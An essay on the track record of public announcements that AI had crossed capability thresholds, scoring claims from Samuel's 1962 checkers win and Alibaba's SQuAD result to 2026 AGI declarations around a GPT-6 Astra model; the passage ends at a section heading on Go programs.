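# The track record of announcements that AI had crossed a capability threshold

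## What it means to announce that AI has crossed a threshold

A threshold announcement is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has already reached a named level of ability. Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have announced that a program could beat masters at a board game, that a chatbot had passed the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone), that software translated as well as human translators, and that a model had become dangerous. The most ambitious announcements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

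### Announcements, forecasts, launches and scores

An announcement that AI has crossed a threshold is easy to confuse with other kinds of news. The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model produced all of these within about two weeks.

In late August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that the company would declare AGI internally by December, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). This was a forecast, not an announcement that a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but a product launch need not include any claim about the system's level of ability. The launch posts listed test scores, which become a threshold announcement only when someone claims that they amount to human ability, general intelligence or danger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made such a claim with a hedge. He told journalists that he personally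 believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without a hedge, writing "AGI has arrived" in a post covered by The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

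At launch, OpenAI also announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the "critical" cybersecurity level of its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules tying dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. OpenAI had earlier slowed the release for more safety testing after determining that the model could reach that level. Acting on that possibility is typical of a precautionary declaration, in which a developer says that nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and then treats the threshold as crossed.

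A forecast that AI will cross a threshold is correct if AI does so by the stated date, but an announcement is correct only if AI has already crossed it. Later progress doesn't make a false announcement true. If someone announces human-level translation today and systems first reach that level in five years, the announcement was wrong, while a forecast made today that they would reach it within ten years was right.

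### What one short sentence leaves open

In January 2018 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba entered a model in a contest on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which holds more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Alibaba's model gave exactly the expected answer 82.44% of the time. The human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, was 82.304%. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief language scientist, hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on the company's news site, Alizila. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

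Shorten that headline to "AI now reads better than people" and consider what a reader would need to know in order to check it.

An announcement that AI has crossed a threshold is based on the result of a particular system. A day later, a different model from Microsoft scored 82.650 on the same test. Both companies had entered specialised models, and general chatbots did worse for years afterwards. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which ChatGPT performed 20% worse than the best systems on a later version of SQuAD.

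A claim that computers read better than humans depends on which texts they were tested on. In *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact pointed out that the exact answer to each question in the SQuAD reading test always appeared in the short passage, so a program could succeed by copying the right phrase. One of the scientists behind SQuAD had told the Verge that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

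The human score of 82.304% on SQuAD came from online workers who were paid $9 an hour and advised to finish five questions in two minutes, which works out to 24 seconds and six cents an answer. SQuAD's makers collected at least three answers to each question, took one as the "human" answer and marked it against the others. Declerck and colleagues note that this method probably understates what people can do. If two sensible readers chose different words, that counted as a human mistake. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, for example, one worker put "Edinburgh" and two put "Scottish Parliament building". The score therefore measured agreement among hurried workers at least as much as it measured reading. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told readers of the fact check that the human score existed to assess the quality of the dataset.

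The winning model failed to give the expected answer to more than one question in six, and it beat the human score by about one question in 735. The recorded price of a human answer is six cents, but Alibaba's announcement did not include a price for the model's answers.

Every announcement of this kind has a narrow reading and a broad reading. The narrow reading covers only what was tested, under the conditions of the test. Here, it was true that a particular model matched the reference answers slightly more often than a particular group of workers did. The broad reading is what an ordinary reader would take the headline to mean, and Full Fact rejected it with the words "They're not." Much disagreement over AI milestones arises because one party defends the narrow reading while the other attacks the broad one.

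### Human baselines and elicitation

Much of the imprecision in such claims comes from the human baseline, the scores against which the AI is compared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out what a sound baseline would need: a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. Actual baselines have fallen well short of this. In SuperGLUE, a well-known set of ten language tests, the human scores for several tasks rest on only 100 examples each, which in the worst case was 3% of the questions the machines had to answer.

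Recent comparisons with people are more careful but still don't settle whether AI has reached human level. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI models build AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task, and both could use an AI coding assistant. The AI builder trailed the stronger person on most tasks. Whether it is at "human level" depends on which of the two people is the standard, and a person with an AI assistant is a different standard from a person without one. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trace contradictory headlines to such differences in the human baseline. On a set of PhD-level science questions, experts average about 70% and the models they cite score 85–88%, but in evaluations of AI agents the best systems have reached only 50–70% of human performance. Both results can be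 correct because the tasks and the people differ.

Disclosure can fix some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers report the statistical uncertainty of the human score and any important differences between the tests given to the people and to the model. But disclosure doesn't help once a benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer reliably separates the best systems. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, to which the old human baseline doesn't apply.

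The machine's score, like the human one, can vary with how the test is run. It depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, software and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning benchmark, published two scores for the same Astra model on launch day: 99.9% inside OpenAI's own harness (the software around the model) and 62.7% inside the foundation's standard one. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that nobody had yet found how to elicit it. A high score can also mislead. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes performance, which a test records, from competence, the underlying ability that people usually want to know about. Quirks in how testers give a task to people and to machines can make the two differ.

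### Crossing dates and the four verdicts

Judging an announcement's timing requires comparing its date with the crossing date, which is the earliest date at which, according to later evidence, an AI system had reached the threshold. The lag is the announcement date minus the crossing date, so it is negative when the announcement came first.

Four verdicts follow. An announcement is premature if no system had reached the level when the announcer spoke, whether or not one did so afterwards. It is accurate if a system had reached the level within the previous six months, and late if that had happened more than six months before. It is unresolved if no agreed test exists or the evidence is too thin for a verdict. An invented case, with a crossing date of 1 June 2020, shows the first three on a timeline:

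| Date | Event | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2019 | A company announces that AI has reached the level | −15 months | Premature |
| 1 June 2020 | An AI system reaches the level | (crossing date) | |
| 1 September 2020 | A research group announces it | +3 months | Accurate |
| 1 June 2022 | A newspaper announces it | +24 months | Late |

The rule deliberately accepts announcements made up to six months after a crossing, because researchers need time to check and publish a result, but none made before it. The company in the table therefore gets no credit for its early announcement, even though the crossing later happened.

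The narrow and broad readings of an announcement usually have different crossing dates, so the same sentence can be accurate on one reading and premature on the other. Later evidence also often changes a crossing date. If someone reruns an old model with better elicitation and finds that it already had the ability, the date moves earlier, and an announcement that looked accurate becomes late. The date moves later if someone finds that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data.

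Unresolved cases differ from failures because the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim was true. In 2023, for example, Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman at understanding language, but added that nobody could claim the opposite either without properly designed experiments.

### False alarms and misses

An announcement made before AI has crossed the threshold is a false alarm to anyone who acts on it at the time. If the announcement comes late, the crossing has gone unannounced for months or years, which is a miss. Either error caused little harm beyond embarrassment while announcements were only news, but both do more harm when something depends on the announcement.

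For years OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, contained a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract dispute. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. The partners had opposite interests in the declaration, because Microsoft would have lost rights it had paid for if AGI was declared too early and kept rights that should have ended if AGI arrived but wasn't declared.

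In October 2025 OpenAI said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. This guarded against OpenAI declaring AGI wrongly, but not against it failing to declare AGI it had reached, since the panel would start work only after a declaration. In April 2026 OpenAI put its payments to Microsoft on a schedule "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause in their contract. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, no contractual right seems to have depended on the remark.

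Safeguards depend on these announcements. Because of the "critical" designation, OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. If the designation was a false alarm, many defenders went without a useful tool for no reason. A miss, meaning a failure to announce a threshold that had been crossed, would have put the same tool in attackers' hands. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman now want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. Such an agreement needs a trigger, a rule that requires a stated action once a stated signal appears. It also needs enough lead time, the time between the signal and the moment when the response must be in place. A late announcement reduces lead time even if it is accurate.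 How many false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one miss depends on the action the trigger requires.

### Who makes announcements, and what they stand to gain

Researchers who claim that a system is superhuman gain attention and a place at the top of a public ranking. The system later disappoints on realistic data, and Declerck and colleagues think such claims harm both the field and the researchers who make them.

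Companies have customers and investors to impress. In his statement on SQuAD, Luo Si immediately went on to mention "exporting the technology to our clients". Nvidia, Huang's company, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and expected to supply 400,000 more chips. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's Texas data centre, who had called the site's town "the birthplace of AGI" while Crusoe was raising about $3 billion. The benefit of such announcements is uncertain, however. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day.

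She also counts two earlier AGI declarations by Huang. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a test he did not mention in September. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives another Nvidia definition, top-tier scores on professional examinations. An announcer who can change the definition is hard to prove wrong. By contrast, a developer that declares its own model dangerous delays sales and invites scrutiny, though it also advertises the model's power.

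The press gains readers by interpreting an announcement broadly and risks a correction, which took two weeks in the SQuAD case. Evaluators, the organisations that test other people's systems, have more reason to be cautious because they depend on their credibility. ARC Prize, for example, published Astra's 99.9% and said that it was not claiming AGI. But evaluators often need a developer's permission to see the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes four outside groups working inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Such rules are needed only if access puts pressure on judgement. No count of early and late announcements exists, so this is a guess, but I expect companies to announce a crossing too early and evaluators too late.

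Having a stake in a claim does not make it false, as The Next Web said of Nvidia's claim. Each announcement has to be scored on the evidence about the system, with both readings of the announcement written out beforehand. The verdicts are worth counting only after that, because a tally of headlines would carry over all their ambiguities. Triggers should be designed last, once the count has shown which error is more common and who tends to make it.

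## How to score an announcement, with checkers as the worked example

Scoring an announcement takes six steps. Their order matters, because anyone who looks at the evidence before fixing the standard can pick a standard that gives the verdict they expected.

1. Copy the claim in the announcer's own words, with the date on which it became public.
2. Write down a narrow reading and a broad reading.
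3. Decide, for each reading, what evidence would settle it.
4. Search the later evidence for the crossing date. It is the date of the achievement itself, even if the proof of it came out years afterwards.
5. Work out the lag.
6. Give each reading its own verdict.

Checkers (draughts) is a good game to practise on because we can check most of the claims made about it against later evidence. Writers in the 1960s and 1970s treated it as a game that computers had mastered, a program won a world title in 1994, and researchers solved the game with a proof in 2007.

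### One game in 1962

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began a checkers program in the early 1950s and worked on it, with breaks, for two decades. The program learned from recorded games, and it made Samuel a pioneer of machine learning. In 1961 the editors of the first anthology of AI research asked him for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel decided to test the program against Robert Nealey, a checkers champion from Stamford, Connecticut, who was blind, and in 1962 the program won. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* gives the moves and the background in a long extract from a 1997 book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer.

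IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players". Schaeffer only paraphrases the newspapers, so IBM's wording is the safer text to score. Under that wording, the claim is that a computer has beaten one of the country's foremost checkers players.

The narrow reading leaves out the praise of Robert Nealey and keeps only the claim that Samuel's program won one game against him. The record of the moves confirms the win, so the verdict is "accurate", and the crossing date is the day of the game.

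On the broad reading, the announcement meant that computers now played checkers better than the best people. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, describe the reporting as giving this impression. To establish that, a program would need to play many games against the strongest players and lose hardly any. A single game isn't enough, especially one that Samuel arranged in order to have a good game to print.

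Nealey was also weaker than IBM suggested. He had not yet won the Connecticut title in 1962 (he won it in 1966), and no recognised master had ever won it. He stayed away from the main national events and seems to have made his name by beating local players. Schaeffer and Lake rated him one class below master at his best. IBM had some reason to overstate his strength, since its president, Thomas Watson, had correctly predicted that an earlier demonstration of the program would raise the company's share price by 15 points.

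Decades later Schaeffer checked the game with his program Chinook. According to its analysis, the position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row. This gave Samuel's program a free king, a piece that can also move backwards. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row, which gave Nealey another chance to draw. He missed it and lost. The published notes praised the program's blunder as a master stroke, and Nealey wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep". Schaeffer knew of nobody who had pointed out the error before him.

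The rematch began within about a year and consisted of six games played by post over more than five months. Nealey won one and drew five. The program then met Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contenders for the world championship, and lost all eight games, four to each. The extract from Schaeffer's book dates these losses to 1966, but Schaeffer and Lake date them to 1965. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, from 1967, says that in 1965 Hellman won four games by post but only drew a hurried one at the board. The program didn't win a game in any of these accounts, so the differences don't affect the verdict. Samuel himself wrote that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters". His agreement matters because most of the other evidence against the program comes from Schaeffer, who built its successor.

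### Finding the crossing date

In May 1977 a program from Duke University beat a grandmaster, Elbert Lowder, in a friendly game but lost the match, with one win, two losses and two draws. Chinook, which Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started in 1989, was the first program to challenge for a world championship. In 1992 it lost to the champion, Marion Tinsley, by four wins to two with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch Tinsley, who died the next year, resigned because of ill health after six straight draws, and Chinook took the title. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* attributes this to "human frailty".

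Chinook later defended its title twice. By the time Schaeffer and Lake wrote, it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) judges that Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996, while Science News dates the ability to beat people to the 1994 title. The crossing date for the broad reading therefore falls between 1994 and 1996, which gives the 1962 announcement a lag of −32 to −34 years, so it is scored as premature. A milder broad reading, that a computer could sometimes beat masters, would move the crossing date to about 1977 and leave the announcement 15 years early.

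A range of dates is good enough when every date in it gives the same verdict. That isn't the case for the news of Chinook's title in 1994. If the news meant only that Chinook held the championship, it was accurate immediately. If it meant that a computer had become the best checkers player in the world, the verdict depends on whether Chinook was already better than Tinsley. Their six draws can't settle that, and no further games were possible, so I would score the broader claim as unresolved.

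### Three senses of "solved"

After 1962, writers went from saying that a program had won a game to treating checkers as "solved". Schaeffer and Lake separate three meanings of the word. A game is *publicly* solved when the media give the impression that it is solved. It is *practically* solved when a program plays better than every human, though not perfectly. It is *provably* solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it.

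Two announcements show how much the choice matters. In February 1978 Clark Whelton wrote in the magazine *Horizon* that computers "had long since been unbeatable at such basic games as checkers". In *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (19 July 2007), the University of Alberta announced that its scientists had solved the game.

| Sense of "solved" | Crossing date | Whelton, February 1978 | University of Alberta, July 2007 |
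|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly | 1962 | No verdict | No verdict |
| Practically | 1994–1996 | −16 to −18 years: premature | +11 to +13 years: late |
| Provably | Late April 2007 | −29 years: premature | Just under +3 months: accurate |

The public sense gets no verdict because it concerns what people believed rather than what the machines could do. It still has a date, which is more than 30 years before the practical one, and the public impression was mistaken for all that time.

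The practical and provable senses need different kinds of evidence. Match results can establish that a program is better than people, but no number of wins shows that it can never lose. For the proof, Schaeffer's group used some programs to work backwards from the end of the game and calculate the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them. Other programs searched lines of play forwards from the start until they reached positions whose outcome the group already had. A first attempt failed in 1997, and the group paused the project until 2001. The computation finished in late April 2007 and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The group published the result almost three months later, well within the six-month allowance.

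Even this careful result was misreported. Science News said that the program had "examined every possible position that can occur on a checkerboard". By the group's own rough figures, the forward search covered about 10<sup>14</sup> positions out of 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, or one in five million. It could skip the rest because a player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The group had *weakly* solved checkers, meaning that its program can always get at least a draw from the starting position. The 2007 work did not *strongly* solve the game, which would require knowing the result of every possible position. The university's announcement was therefore accurate, but a claim that computers had determined the outcome of every checkers position would have been premature.

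### Claims that mix present and future

Many announcements also contain forecasts. The rule is to score only the statements about what a system has already done, and to keep the forecasts as evidence of when people expected the threshold to be crossed.

A 1965 paper by Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, contains both claims about the present and a forecast, which need to be scored separately. *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020) reprints the paper in full. Bellman called Samuel's checkers program the most successful game-playing program so far, and said that his mathematical method could find the best play in most chess endings with only kings and pawns, using the computers of the day. He also thought it safe to predict that "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game", given bigger computers. That forecast missed its deadline by about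 32 years.

Bellman's sentence was still a forecast, since predicting that checkers would be solved within ten years implies that it hadn't been solved yet. Schaeffer nevertheless put the sentence first in a sample of "nonsense" that, in his view, kept alive the myth that checkers was a solved game. Counting it as a false announcement would attribute to Bellman a claim he did not make.

His paper also makes an in-between claim that the method could "in all probability" determine the best play for the whole of checkers. A claim about what a method could do is best treated as a forecast until some system has done it.

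Metaphors need the same care. In January 1980 Martin Gardner reported in *Scientific American* that one of the Duke researchers believed their program was "knocking at the door" of the world championship, which amounts to a forecast. He also reported that two of its developers regarded it as about the tenth strongest player in the world. That is a claim about the present, but there is too little evidence to judge it, because the match against Lowder was only five games long and the team had decided against playing Tinsley.

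### What the mistake cost

Schaeffer and Lake blame the win over Nealey for the neglect of checkers. AI researchers classified the game as uninteresting and took up chess, and checkers went largely unstudied for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his application from the year before, for AI research using checkers. The member's reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

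Schaeffer has a stake in this account, and the agency may have had reasons beyond one remark at a conference. Chess would probably have drawn researchers away anyway because it was more famous, and the Duke program shows that some people kept working on checkers. But his explanation is plausible, because researchers who think a problem is solved stop working on it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct them.

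The correction had been in print since 1967, when Samuel's paper recorded the defeats. In private letters he apologised for the misunderstanding and admitted that he had no idea how to make the program good enough to face the world champion. A 1977 draft press note in the SAILDART archive, which preserves files from Stanford's AI laboratory, was also cautious about a contest between the Duke program and a 1970 version of Samuel's. It calls the contest less definitive than one might have liked, suggests a rematch and mentions a request to the American Checker Federation for an authoritative evaluation of the games. Less than a year later, *Horizon* printed the word "unbeatable".

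### Lists of failures

Schaeffer's sample of nonsense has six quotations, from 1965 to 1980. Two of them are Bellman's forecast and Gardner's report on the Duke program. The other four writers said that computers were already unbeatable or virtually unbeatable at checkers, or could calculate to the end of the game. All four were at least 14 years early.

Schaeffer's quotations are good evidence that the false belief existed and lasted, but they don't show how often magazines were wrong, because he picked them for being false. If magazines printed 400 statements about computer checkers in those years and four were wrong, the failure rate would be 1%. If they printed eight and four were wrong, it would be 50%. The list would be the same in both cases, so calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the statements that were right.

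Corporate histories have the opposite fault. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* moves from Samuel's program to the company's later successes in backgammon, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A reader who treated it as a representative sample would conclude that AI milestones rarely disappoint.

### Standards that move

Hindsight can also change the standard. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. Whelton's phrase "such basic games as checkers" may be an example, though an odd one, because machines did not yet have the ability.

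An experiment by the researchers Monin and Santoro, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, offers some support. They gave about 800 people an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then asked them to rate how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. This shows people redrawing a boundary in response to news about AI, but it is only indirect evidence for the scoring of announcements, since nobody was asked to judge an old milestone.

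The AI effect raises the bar, so scorers mark accurate announcements as premature. For example, a critic might say that Chinook never really played checkers because it only searched through positions. Even if that is right, nobody who announced its 1994 title claimed anything about how the program thought.

Relying on generous later accounts makes an announcement easier to score as correct. In their obituary *Arthur Samuel*, McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) called Nealey the Connecticut state champion and said that he had ranked fourth in the nation. Both men were leading figures in AI, and Feigenbaum had co-edited the anthology that printed the game. Yet in 1962 even IBM had claimed only that Nealey was a *former* champion. If he had been the fourth-best player in the country, the win would have been much better evidence of master-level play. IBM's own history is now more careful and quotes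 "checkers master" as Nealey's description of himself. It still calls the program's later record against people "mixed", which is generous, because the program did not win a game in the rematch or against either championship contender.

Fixing the readings and the evidence in advance limits both kinds of drift. It also helps to describe opponents and human baselines from competition results or from records made at the time of the announcement, rather than from later tributes. Neither precaution eliminates drift, because whoever writes down the two readings today usually knows what happened after the announcement.

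### The choice of the 33 announcements

The 33 announcements below meet three conditions. Each was prominent, meaning that a well-known researcher, company, journal or news outlet made or spread it. Each has a date, and each was later examined, which gives something to score it against. Samuel's win meets all three conditions. Bellman's prediction doesn't qualify because it was a forecast, and Whelton's aside in *Horizon* was too minor.

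Each condition distorts the sample. Bold claims become prominent more easily than modest ones and are more often wrong. Late announcements are less likely to become prominent, since few editors want to report that a machine can do something it could already do two years ago. Requiring a date favours product launches and published papers over beliefs that spread gradually, although the belief that checkers was solved spread gradually and did more damage than any single article. Critics tend to examine claims they already doubt, so a correct announcement may drop out because nobody checked it. The newest announcements have had the least scrutiny and are more likely to end up unresolved.

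Because most of these distortions push the same way, the 33 probably include a larger share of premature announcements, and a smaller share of late ones, than all announcements do. Nobody can calculate the size of these differences without a full list of announcements, which doesn't exist. Thresholds that AI crossed without any announcement can't appear in such a sample and need a separate search.

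Comparisons between groups of announcements are only somewhat safer, because each group may have been selected differently. Anyone can look up the result of a public match, but a developer's claim that its model is dangerous is often based on tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

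## Checking claims that rest on contests: games and the Turing test

A contest has a date, a score and witnesses, so when someone announces that a machine has beaten or fooled people in one, the reported result is nearly always true. A headline about one match also suggests that machines now do better than people in general, which is harder to establish. Support for that broader claim depends on how strong the opponent was, how many games or judges took part, what the rules allowed and whether the result held up later.

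The table scores eight such announcements. In each case, the reported result did happen, and as far as anyone can tell, it happened shortly before the announcement. The narrow reading is therefore accurate for all eight, and only the broad reading needs a separate verdict.

| Announcement | Reported result | Broad reading | Verdict on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, January 1966 | Some users were hard to convince that a chatbot wasn't human | People can't tell a program from a person | Premature, −58 to −59 years |
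| BKG 9.8, July 1979 | Beat the world backgammon champion 7–1 | Plays better than the best people | Premature, −12 to −20 years |
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | Beat the world chess champion 3½–2½ | Plays better than the best people | Unresolved |
| Eugene Goostman, June 2014 | Fooled 10 of 30 judges | A program has passed the Turing test | Premature, −10 to −11 years |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Beat a leading Go professional 4–1 | Plays better than the best people | Accurate |
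| Libratus, January 2017 | Beat four poker professionals over 120,000 hands | Beats the best people at poker | Premature, about −2½ years |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Beat two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each | Plays better than the best people | Premature, no crossing date |
| GPT-4.5, March 2025 | Judges took it for the human in 73% of chats | People can't tell AI from a person in conversation | Unresolved |

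### How much a short match can show

Hans Berliner wrote the backgammon program BKG 9.8 at Carnegie Mellon University. On 15 July 1979 it beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, by seven points to one. Backgammon players can double the stakes during a game, which is how the program got seven points from four wins in five games.

Suppose the two were equally matched, so that each game was like a coin toss. Five games can then go 32 equally likely ways. The program wins all five games in 1 of these and exactly four games in 5 others, so it wins at least four games in 6 of the 32, or 19% of the time. Equal players would produce such a score fairly often, so the score is weak evidence of a difference. The 19% is not the probability that the players were equal.

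*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) estimates that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class player about a third of the time. A program as good as Villa, the world champion, would win half the time. The program's victory was therefore only about one and a half times as likely if it played at Villa's level as if it played at a good intermediate level, so the result is weak evidence of champion strength.

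Individual moves gave better evidence, because there were many more of them. Villa had a real choice on 80 moves, and Berliner checked what the program would have played each time. It chose the same move as Villa on 51. Among the other 29, its choice was clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and Berliner didn't feel able to judge the remaining 21. He concluded that Villa was the better player and that the program had had somewhat better dice. In *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, Bishop describes Berliner as an intermediate player and reports him saying that he was still slightly better than the program.

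AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, also won four games out of five when it played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, in March 2016. Go has no dice, but players still have good and bad days, and the arithmetic is the same for both results. After four wins in five games, a 95% interval for the winner's true winning rate runs from 38% to 96%, so the winner could be anything from the weaker player to an overwhelming favourite.

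Deep Blue's score was even less informative. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The draws favour neither side, and an equally strong player would win at least two of the three decisive games half the time.

Detecting realistic differences in skill takes much longer contests. Berliner called a 60% share of wins in backgammon "quite extreme". An organiser would need between 150 and 200 games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a player who wins 60% of games from one who wins half, at the usual 95% confidence level.

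Only the poker match was on a larger scale. Libratus, another Carnegie Mellon program, played four professionals at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em for 20 days. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Communications of the ACM gives the margin as 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) and the statistical significance as 99.98%. Luck affects poker so much that, even winning at this rate, Libratus would have needed about 30,000 hands to reach the 95% standard. The organisers dealt the same cards twice with the sides swapped, so that neither side could get better cards overall.

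### Opponents and rules

Even a long match supports only a claim about the game that was played. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus's opponents as top specialists in the two-player form. Two of them had played in the 2015 match in which professionals beat the university's previous program, Claudico.

Most people, however, think of poker as a game for a whole table, and the number of players also changes the mathematics. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that can't lose on average whatever the opponent does, and a program can try to approximate it. With three or more players there is no such guarantee. Brown and Sandholm published Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player tables, in July 2019. The January 2017 headline about "top poker pros", if read broadly, was therefore about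 two and a half years premature, even though the match it reported had the best statistics of any here.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the first AI to defeat a top professional at StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time. The system had beaten Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. An evenly matched player would win all five games of a match only 3% of the time, and all ten games about once in a thousand attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the results and the conditions of the matches matter more.

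Players of StarCraft II choose one of three alien races, and professionals specialise. TLO normally played Zerg but met AlphaStar as Protoss, the only race it could play, on the only map it had trained for. MaNa specialised in Protoss and was, according to DeepMind, one of the ten strongest Protoss players. Both men had to move a camera around the map, while AlphaStar received data on every visible unit at once. AlphaStar also used a pool of differently trained agents, so it was hard for a person to learn an opponent's habits from one game to the next.

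DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and attributed its wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later it clarified that TLO's figure included rapid-fire keys and that AlphaStar's effective speed in short bursts, which can decide a battle, was sometimes higher than either man's. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found the comparison harder than it looked, but mostly agreed with critics that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could.

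DeepMind then built a version that had to use the camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in a live exhibition. A single game is weak evidence for either side, and the prototype had trained for only seven days. Better evidence came in October 2019, when DeepMind published results for an improved AlphaStar that used the camera, had a limit on its speed and could play all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players but still below the very best, so the broad claim made nine months earlier was premature. No later match gives a clear date for AI surpassing the best players.

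### What later play added

Later backgammon programs showed how far BKG 9.8 had been from the level of the best players. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, by having it play against itself, and in the 1990s it and its successors equalled and then overtook the best players. The exact year is debatable, but it was at least 12 years after Villa's defeat.

The chess claim is harder to judge. IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and retired Deep Blue, so nobody could measure its strength with more games. In 2002 and 2003, Kasparov and his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew three matches between them against leading commercial programs. Machines then pulled ahead. The Hydra computer beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top players, by 5½ to ½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

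As with Chinook's checkers title in 1994, Deep Blue's games against the champion were too few to settle which side was better, and no more could follow. The broad claim that computers had overtaken people at chess therefore remains unresolved. The announcement was premature by about eight years if Deep Blue was no better than the programs of 2003, but those programs' results are weak evidence of its strength, because they ran on ordinary computers and searched far fewer positions.

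AlphaGo's later results all supported the claim. Around the end of 2016, a new version played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won every one. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Lee's single win was the only one anyone managed against AlphaGo in public play. The later versions were stronger than the one Lee faced, so their results don't strictly prove that the program was already the best in March 2016. But combined with its four wins out of five against Lee, they make "accurate" the most reasonable verdict. BKG 9.8 also won four out of five, so its different verdict is due entirely to evidence from outside the match.

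### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

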